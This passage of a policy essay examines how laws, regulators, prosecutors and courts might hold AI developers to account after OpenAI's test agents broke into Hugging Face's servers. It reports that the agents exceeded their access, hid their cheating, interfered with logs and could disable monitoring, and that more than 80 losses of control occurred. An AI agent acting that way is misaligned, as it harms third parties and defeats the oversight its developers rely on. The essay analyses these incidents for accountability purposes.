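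A system that depends on developers' candour exposes the candid ones to investigation. LASST, for example, built its suit partly on OpenAI's own technical report. Suppose a developer finds in its logs that one of its agents has broken into a stranger's server, and that disclosing this would lead to $20 million in penalties, damages and legal fees. If a concealed incident has a one in four chance of coming out and would then lead to the same costs, silence costs $5 million on average. To make disclosure cheaper, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $60 million for concealment.

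California's new reporting law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. At that level, a developer is better off financially reporting an incident only if at least 95% of concealed incidents would come out anyway. This calculation leaves out other risks of concealment, such as angry customers, leaks by staff and possible obstruction charges. It also omits the benefit of looking responsible, which OpenAI and Anthropic presumably valued when they published.

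### What developers have to report

The California law is SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. A developer of the most capable models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or steals or alters them, and death or injury results;
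- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

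The Hugging Face intrusion clearly does not meet the first three, because nobody was killed or injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

But the exclusion applies only to the fourth item, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The agents also hid their cheating and interfered with logs, and a regulator could argue that the test was never meant to elicit that behaviour. The regulator would still have to show that the deception pointed to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This looks like a respectable case under the statute's wording, but the developer's own lawyers first decide whether to report, and they have little reason to read the law that way.

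SB 53's reporting duty has other limits. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that does not look for failures has nothing to report. Reports go to a state office, not the public, and KQED found no American law that requires AI companies to disclose such failures publicly. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, told KQED that it is still strong but the work is not done.

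New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered more incidents than California's law. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, which would fairly easily have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident". New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but about much the same events.

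Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors are allowed to see test logs, they could find incidents that the company had missed or preferred not to classify, but a yearly audit would come too late to interrupt a test that is going wrong.

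Other industries must report near misses as well as disasters. American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain failures in flight, such as a fire or a malfunctioning flight control, even if everybody lands safely. Chemical companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information suggesting that a substance poses a substantial risk. Still, DuPont held back information on the dangers of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, for two decades. The EPA learned of it in 2001 from a lawyer who had found the documents while suing the company on behalf of a farmer in West Virginia. Although the reporting duty did not bring the information to light, it gave the EPA a simple charge to bring against DuPont, which settled in 2005.

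A rule requiring developers to report near misses might have mattered in July. According to LASST, OpenAI took a hijacked internal tool offline on 5 July. If the law had covered escapes and allowed 72 hours to report them, a regulator would have had a report by 8 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But an official might not have read it in time, or might have lacked the power to stop the tests.

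### Why the victim may not sue

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff. Federal hacking law lets the victim of an intrusion sue within two years of discovering the damage if it lost at least $5,000. California's hacking law allows three years. Hugging Face could therefore wait until the summer of 2028 or later, but it has shown no sign of wanting to sue. OpenAI said in July that the two companies were working together on a fuller account of the attack. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, sounded more amazed than angry when he wrote on social media that it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"

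Hugging Face's restraint makes commercial sense. It depends on AI developers publishing open models on its platform, as OpenAI has done. The loss it could prove is probably the cost of cleaning up, which is small compared with the value of its relationship with OpenAI. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers demand records of Hugging Face's own security, including how credentials leaked and whether customers' data got out. Many victims of AI agents will be in the same position, because organisations worth breaking into often buy from the developer or depend on it.

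A private settlement can satisfy a victim and still weaken deterrence, because the victim bargains over its own loss, not the danger to everyone else. If OpenAI compensates Hugging Face with money or free services, the next organisation its agents harm gains nothing. Someone has to sue on behalf of the public. To do so, LASST had to rely on its own staff's lost hours, whereas public enforcers do not need to have suffered a loss.

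### Federal agencies

By early December 2026, no federal agency had announced a lawsuit or charges over the intrusions. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment in July, although OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The inquiry can make facts public, but a senator has no power to impose fines.

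The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further. On 30 September it confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency opened the inquiry in the summer and plans to ask METR and the companies for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. Neither network's report described the conduct under examination, so the intrusions may be only part of it.

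If the FTC does act, it will probably start with an order rather than a fine, because for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices it can normally only order the company to change. It can seek penalties if the company then disobeys. Developers invite outside evaluators in voluntarily, and the request to METR may lead them to invite fewer if the evaluators' files end up with the government.

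Agencies can also drop an investigation before it becomes a case. *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, tracks the federal enforcement actions that the second Trump administration inherited. It reports that agencies cancelled or froze 159 actions against 166 companies in the administration's first year. The Justice Department accounted for 53, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for 45, the SEC for 30 and the FTC for 11. Consumer protection cases made up 40% of the total. In a separate count in August 2025, the group found that about one in four of the companies that benefited were technology companies.

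Public Citizen compiled its list from government records, court and securities filings, and news reports, which is a reasonable method for the purpose. It warns that the list is incomplete because agencies do not publish everything they do. It also acknowledges that an open investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and that another administration might also have dropped some of the cases.

Public Citizen's estimate of avoided penalties is weaker than its count of cases. It calculates that at least 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion, but 58% of that comes from the SEC's case against the cryptocurrency company Ripple. The SEC had sought $1.95 billion and eventually accepted $125 million, the penalty a federal judge had already set in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Another 21% is restitution that prosecutors sought from Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom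 Trump pardoned. Without those two cases, the total is about $650 million.

Defenders of the administration can also fairly object that total resolutions have changed less than the cancellations suggest, since Public Citizen counts what agencies dropped from an inherited list, not what they began or finished. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the government recorded more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. That was the highest annual total ever. But this record says little about AI cases, because much of the money came from suits started by private whistleblowers, whom the act rewards with a share of what the government recovers. An engineer who reports that an AI agent has hacked a stranger's computer can expect no such reward. An AI case would depend on officials choosing to bring a novel and difficult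 prosecution, the kind that a government cutting back on enforcement can most easily avoid.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers liability to new rules, but liability depends on somebody bringing cases. If federal agencies do not, only private plaintiffs and the states are left to do so.

### The states

State attorneys general have been much quicker. Most of them are elected, they can sue under broad consumer protection laws, and they need no permission from Washington. These are their main actions against OpenAI:

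| Date in 2026 | Who | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Florida's statewide prosecutors | ChatGPT's exchanges with the gunman in a university shooting | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |
| 1 June | Florida's Attorney General | ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Civil suit, not yet at trial |
| June | 42 attorneys general | Advertising, user data, minors | New York subpoena |
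| August | Alabama's Attorney General | Hugging Face attack | Subpoena |
| 14 October | Eight states | ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Separate suits in state courts |
| 16 November | California's Attorney General | Hugging Face attack and other escapes during testing | Complaint filed |

Most of these legal actions concern ChatGPT's conversations with the public, because harm from those conversations is easier for outsiders to discover. When a chatbot encourages someone to hurt himself, his family knows, and the police can examine the transcript on his phone, whereas evidence about a test that went wrong is on the developer's servers.

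Florida's criminal investigation began after prosecutors read the chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025, killing two people and injuring several others. The investigation was still open when the state filed its civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The civil suit does not require proof of a guilty mind. Its allegations still concern what people at the company knew and said, because the state claims that OpenAI and Altman suppressed internal safety warnings and told the public that ChatGPT was safe.

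The eight states that sued in October make similar claims. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter users and simulate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want a court to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That last demand would extend a consumer case to the company's research, and a judge may well be reluctant to grant it. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

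The states have recent experience of making technology companies pay. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, noted that the October suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The wider inquiry into OpenAI may take a similar course. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, describes a New York subpoena for documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, older users and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

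Two states have opened investigations into the Hugging Face attack. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

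California's subpoenas are the best evidence so far that a public enforcer can find out more than a developer volunteers. In its dealings with Bonta's office, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control. But Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A lawsuit gives California a stronger tool, because a judge can punish a party that holds back evidence during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand it over.

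Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Its title page does not mention SB 53. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed test environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. These claims concern what OpenAI's managers chose and what they told people, so a court would not have to decide whether an AI agent's act counts as the company's.

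The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. California's courts have applied the doctrine broadly. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to apply the doctrine to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case is closer to a traditional nuisance than either of those, because its agents entered other people's systems without permission. Its better defence may be that the danger has passed, since abatement is a remedy for a nuisance that still exists. Bonta's count of more than 80 incidents partly counters that defence, as does his allegation that OpenAI reported in early October that its internal agents could disable monitoring.

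Bonta wants new practices, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before the middle of December.

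### The European Commission

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand information, and it may be the first enforcer to test whether safety law covers a developer's internal experiments. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, so providing too little information is riskier than it was in California.

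Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU, because the Act deals with risks to the Union.

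The companies' best defence is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disputed on this ground whether the Act applied as soon as the requests became public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a test environment.

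The defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The exemption may not cover tests on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the market. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The mention of development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a view that seems to rely on this reading.

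OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which goes further than the American reporting laws. Signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved. An attack on another company's live systems fits that description better than it fits anything in SB 53.

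Timing may help the companies. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins. OpenAI will probably argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct in July. The Commission could answer that the duty to manage the risk continues, and that the agents' later behaviour came after its enforcement power began.

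## How criminal cases against large companies end

If federal prosecutors ever charge a large AI developer, they will probably negotiate an end to the case, as they do with most companies. Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, but most were small and privately owned, so their cases are a poor guide to what would happen to OpenAI or Google. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, more than a third of the 110 had committed environmental crimes and 23% had committed fraud.

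Most companies prosecuted in recent decades have been small. According to Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, the government prosecuted 4,946 corporations from 1992 to 2021, or about 165 a year. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees and about 6% had 1,000 or more. Courts sentenced fewer companies from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025, about 98 a year, with a low of 80 in 2024. In 2025, though, 19% of the organisations sentenced had at least 1,000 employees, roughly three times the share in 1992 to 2021. One year is too little to establish a trend, but those 21 or so cases show that a large company can't assume it will escape conviction.

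### What larger companies negotiate

The Commission leaves out deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs). The best public tally of them comes from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists 74 corporate resolutions in 2025, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. Eight of the 74 were DPAs, six were NPAs, and nearly all the rest were guilty pleas, with a handful of declinations. Companies paid about $4.4 billion in total, roughly half the $8.5 billion paid in 2024, and $3.1 billion of the 2025 total came from guilty pleas.

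Convictions have declined for a long time, but deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) rose before they fell. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) cites a count of 34 such agreements between 1993 and 2005. Federal agencies signed hundreds in the following decade. The decline began around 2022. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that it coincided with a September 2022 Justice Department memo that changed how prosecutors decide what to charge, but the firm doesn't claim to know the cause.

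Guilty pleas have also become more common in the largest cases. Between 2009 and 2020, prosecutors let six companies settle for criminal penalties of $1 billion or more through a DPA or an NPA, although in two of those cases a subsidiary or affiliate pleaded guilty. In 2021, the average DPA or NPA brought in about $142 million, while the average for other criminal settlements was about $11 million (Haugh and McCartney 2024), so a company that paid a lot had usually avoided a conviction. Since 2022, every resolution worth $1 billion or more has included a guilty plea, eight of them in four years. Given recent practice, some part of a large AI developer that caused a disaster would quite likely plead guilty, provided that prosecutors brought a case at all.

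Gibson Dunn's tally is also incomplete, because the firm relies on public information and has tracked guilty pleas only since 2022. It found 248 pleas between 2022 and 2025. Courts sentenced 402 organisations in the four corresponding fiscal years, about nine in ten of them after a plea, so the firm probably misses around a third of pleas, though the periods don't line up exactly. The missing pleas are presumably unannounced ones by small companies. Neither source counts investigations that prosecutors close without telling anyone, or the inherited cases that agencies cancelled in 2025. Nobody can therefore say what share of serious crimes by large companies ends in any resolution.

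### Why prosecutors hesitate to convict

Much of the reluctance to convict large companies stems from the case of Arthur Andersen. In 2001 it was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed that December after years of hiding its debts. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June a jury convicted it. Federal rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that business in August. De Franco and colleagues put the layoffs at 28,000, and most of those laid off had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not adequately explained to the jury the guilty intent it needed to find, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

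In 1999, Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, issued guidelines requiring prosecutors to consider the harm that charging a company would do to innocent employees and shareholders. The Justice Department rewrote those guidelines in 2003, after the Andersen case, and named deferred prosecution as an option. Prosecutors fear the sentence less than the loss of licences, contracts, lenders and customers that can follow a conviction.

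The evidence suggests that prosecutors exaggerate the danger that a conviction will destroy a company. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) cites the lawyer Gabriel Markoff, who found that none of the corporate convictions he studied from 2001 to 2010 put the company out of business. Prosecutors may have convicted only companies they expected to survive, which limits the finding. But some of the companies that have pleaded guilty since then were very large and heavily regulated. In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS agreed to plead guilty over the rigging of currency or interest rates. The Securities and Exchange Commission waived rules that would otherwise have barred them from parts of their business, and all five stayed in business.

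In 2012, the oil company BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter over the explosion that killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The Environmental Protection Agency then barred it from new federal contracts, but lifted the ban in March 2014. A conviction can therefore have real consequences, but officials can usually limit them, and prosecutors can ask those officials what they intend to do before choosing a charge.

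DPAs may not protect innocent employees either. De Franco and colleagues compared 109 companies that had signed a DPA or an NPA with 496 prosecuted companies. After three years, growth in the number of employees was 11 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements than at the prosecuted ones, and sales growth was 11.2 points lower. Their shareholders' market-adjusted returns were also 15.5 points lower after one year and 21.4 points lower after three.

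The draft is preliminary, and these gaps don't show that DPAs cause the damage. Prosecutors choose who gets a DPA, and if they choose companies that a conviction might put out of business, those companies are likely to do worse afterwards anyway. The study also measures returns from the settlement, so if investors had already marked down the prosecuted companies when the government indicted them, their shares had less room to fall. The study does undermine the confident claim that a DPA spares the workforce.

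Most of the Andersen problem does not apply to AI developers. Andersen failed because federal rules required a clean record for its main business, and nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an AI model. A conviction could cost a developer its federal contracts, but agencies have discretion over that, as they had with BP. Prosecutors might worry instead about the many businesses that build on a developer's models, but those businesses could keep using the models after a guilty plea unless a judge ordered otherwise.

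### The bargain for companies that report themselves

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department published its first department-wide policy on corporate leniency. It replaced the policies of individual offices, except in antitrust cases, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses the misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating factors such as very severe harm or a recent criminal record. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes this outcome as guaranteed. The company still has to hand over any gains from the crime.

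The second tier covers a "near miss", where the company cooperated and fixed the problems but either its report did not count as voluntary or an aggravating factor called for a criminal resolution. According to A&O Shearman, such a company normally gets an NPA that lasts less than three years, with no monitor and 50% to 75% off the penalty. In all other cases, prosecutors decide the form of the resolution and the size of the discount. Only companies benefit, so an executive who committed the crime gets no protection from the employer's report.

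The Hugging Face intrusion would fit the near-miss tier better than the first, because a prosecutor could argue that a company that comes forward after its victim, as OpenAI did, has not reported voluntarily. Anthropic has a stronger claim to the first tier, since it found its three break-ins by searching its own records. If it told prosecutors promptly, and if the break-ins were crimes at all, it could expect a declination. It would have almost no profits to give up in return, since a developer earns nothing when its model gets into someone else's server.

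Whether the policy makes a company more willing to come forward depends on what the company expects silence to cost. Suppose that an intrusion would bring a criminal fine of $40 million and $10 million in damages and other costs, and that the company sees a one in four chance of discovery if it stays silent. Silence then costs $12.5 million on average, while reporting costs $10 million if a declination removes the whole fine, so the company does better to report. If the harm is severe enough to count as an aggravating factor, the company can expect only the near-miss discount, which reduces the fine to between $10 million and $20 million. Reporting then costs between $20 million and $30 million, and silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 40% to 60%. Severe harm is harder to hide, which makes up part of the difference, but the policy still gives companies the weakest incentive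 to report the incidents that regulators most need to know about.

These calculations all assume that a fine is a real possibility. If prosecutors can't prove that anyone at a developer knew what its agents were doing, the expected fine is close to zero, and leniency is worth almost nothing to the company.

Only six of the 74 resolutions that Gibson Dunn counted in 2025 cited a voluntary disclosure. All six ended on good terms for the company, four in declinations (three of which required the company to give up its gains) and two in NPAs. The firm adds that these companies almost certainly made their disclosures under the previous administration, so the cases are weak evidence of how companies will respond to the new policy. The count would not include companies that reported themselves and never heard from prosecutors again.

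### Boeing's three agreements

The criminal case against Boeing tested what happens when a company breaks a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed a system that adjusts the plane's flight automatically, and the pilots were unfamiliar with the change. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the system. The department filed the agreement the same day.

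Under the DPA, Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that most of that sum, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines, Boeing's own customers. The fine was $243.6 million. The department negotiated the agreement without the victims' families. In February 2020 it had told a representative of some of them that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that excluding the families had broken the law on victims' rights, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

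The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. On 14 May the department declared that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud. The company could now face trial on the original charge, with its signed admission as evidence.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud conspiracy. The deal included a fine of $243.6 million, at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, and an independent monitor (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). Boeing depends heavily on defence contracts, which a conviction can put at risk, so its lawyers had evidently concluded that the company could withstand one. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December, in part because Boeing could have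 vetoed the government's choice of monitor, and the case was set for trial in June 2025.

The trial never happened. On 29 May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

| | DPA, January 2021 | Plea agreement, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
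| For victims' families | $500 million fund | Amount left to the judge | A further $444.5 million |
| Compliance and safety | Better programme, no fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside check | None; Boeing reports on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant whom Boeing chooses |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| What became of it | Boeing breached it | The judge rejected it | In force |

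The NPA gave the families more money than the plea deal, and some of them supported it for that or other reasons. But the public lost the conviction and the monitor that the plea deal would have brought. O'Connor had rejected that deal because its monitor was not independent enough, and the NPA included no monitor.

The department defended the NPA mainly by pointing to the risk of losing. Fortune (2025) reported its argument that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. In March 2022, a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot and the only individual prosecutors charged over the crashes. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas called the claim of litigation risk "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession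 to every element of the crime. O'Connor also pointed out that Forkner's defence, that he was a scapegoat for a failure of the whole company's culture, matched the government's case against Boeing.

His criticism on this point is convincing, because the acquittal of one employee who blames his employer is weak evidence about the odds of convicting an employer that has confessed. O'Connor also noted that the DPA let the government alone decide whether Boeing had breached it, so a dispute over the breach was not much of a risk either.

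O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Under the case law of his appeals court, a judge may refuse a prosecutor's request to drop a case only if the prosecutor acts in bad faith, gives no real reasons or fails to consult the victims. Disagreeing with the prosecutor about the public interest is not enough.

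The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that the department had consulted the families adequately in 2025, that the dispute over the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that they had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. They left open whether a court can ever set aside a DPA or an NPA. They confirmed that the government can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, which the families had disputed. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), and the dismissal still stood in early December.

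A DPA or an NPA therefore binds a company only as far as the Justice Department chooses to enforce it. The department knew that Boeing had broken its first agreement, yet the company has avoided a conviction more than seven years after the first crash. Neither the judge nor the victims' families could enforce the terms. Some other countries give judges more control. Canada, for example, introduced similar agreements in 2018 and requires a superior court to approve each one.

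In the American arrangement, an AI developer's settlement with one administration could lose its force under the next. A developer that expected this would take its promises less seriously.

### TD Bank's conviction

Unlike Boeing's plea deal, the one the Justice Department reached with Toronto-Dominion, one of Canada's largest banks, held. In October 2024 two of the bank's American units pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy to launder money and failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Prosecutors said that the bank had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, and that three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to the department and regulators, accept a monitor for three years and serve five years of probation. A banking regulator also capped the size of its American retail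 business.

Twelve years earlier, prosecutors had let HSBC, an even larger bank, settle with a DPA after it failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. Holder, by then attorney general, told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. TD's plea suggests that size was less of an obstacle than he thought. TD kept its banking licences and its customers, and within about a year its shares were trading well above their pre-plea price.

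The comparison between the two cases is limited because TD pleaded guilty before the change of administration, while O'Connor's rejection delayed Boeing's case until after it. TD's Canadian parent also avoided a conviction, because only the American units pleaded guilty. A developer that trains models in one company and runs its products through another could ask for the same treatment, and prosecutors who wanted a conviction without much collateral harm might agree.

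Slabe treats the charge over TD's safeguards as a precedent for his proposed offence. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at the top of the bank wanted to help drug traffickers, but the charge depended on a duty that federal law already placed on banks. No federal law requires AI developers to maintain safeguards of that kind, so prosecutors could not bring an equivalent charge over an escaped agent.

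### Whether companies reoffend

A resolution should make the company less likely to break the law again, but opponents of DPAs say that it rarely does. Their main evidence is Public Citizen's list of repeat offenders, which Progressive Charlestown's *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019) describes. Public Citizen found 38 cases in which a company that had signed a DPA or an NPA later faced a new criminal enforcement action. The Justice Department punished only seven of those companies for violating their agreements, and fully prosecuted only three: UBS, Barclays and the engineering company Aibel. The other four got longer agreements, sometimes with an additional penalty. Public Citizen later estimated that 15% of the department's agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders, most of them large multinationals.

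These counts are good evidence that the department seldom fully enforces its agreements, but weaker evidence about whether agreements reform companies. A bank with 200,000 employees will commit more crimes than a firm with 20, whatever its last settlement required. A company's new offence may also have been unrelated to the old one, or may have happened before it signed. And a count of companies that signed agreements can't show how often they would have reoffended if they had been convicted instead.

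Shirley tried to make that comparison using a registry that law professors at Duke and Virginia had built from court papers and press releases. She found 212 resolutions with American public companies between 2001 and 2018, of which 127 were deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements and 85 were guilty pleas. By her count, 22 companies, about one in eight, settled more than once, including JPMorgan, which settled four times.

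Shirley's main test compares each company before and after its first settlement, controlling for the company's fixed characteristics and for trends that affect every company. After a DPA or an NPA, a company was 14 percentage points less likely in a given year to commit a crime that the department went on to prosecute. There was no detectable change after a guilty plea, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. She suggests that the reforms that come with DPAs may explain the difference.

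There are several reasons to doubt this finding. Her measure seems to include the original crime, so every company would have at least one criminal year before its settlement, and some fall afterwards would follow from the definition alone. The falls would be largest for schemes that lasted years, which DPAs tend to settle. In her data, 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases ended in a DPA or an NPA, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in a plea, so she is partly comparing long bribery schemes with pollution. Among financial crimes alone, the falls were similar, at 18 points after a DPA and 21 points after a plea, although the second figure is very imprecise because that group had only 18 pleas.

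Her data also stop in 2018, and she estimates that crimes take two to four years to reach punishment. Many crimes by companies that settled in 2015 or 2016 would therefore not have come to light by then.

Shirley also found that companies that signed DPAs became 7 percentage points more likely in a given year to break federal, state or local regulations, while those that pleaded guilty showed no change. She counts this against DPAs, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, violations rose in both groups, by 9 points after a DPA and 15 after a plea. She acknowledges that prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one form of resolution over another, and that the associations she found don't establish cause.

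The study therefore gives no good reason to think that a conviction reforms a company better than a DPA does, and only weak reasons to think that a DPA works better. The Justice Department holds records that would help settle the question but has been slow to examine it, and outside researchers still have to assemble their own data. In December 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no measures of whether its agreements reduced corporate crime, and recommended that it develop some. Three years later Lanny Breuer, who then ran the department's Criminal Division, claimed that DPAs had a "truly transformative effect" on companies.

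### The defence of DPAs

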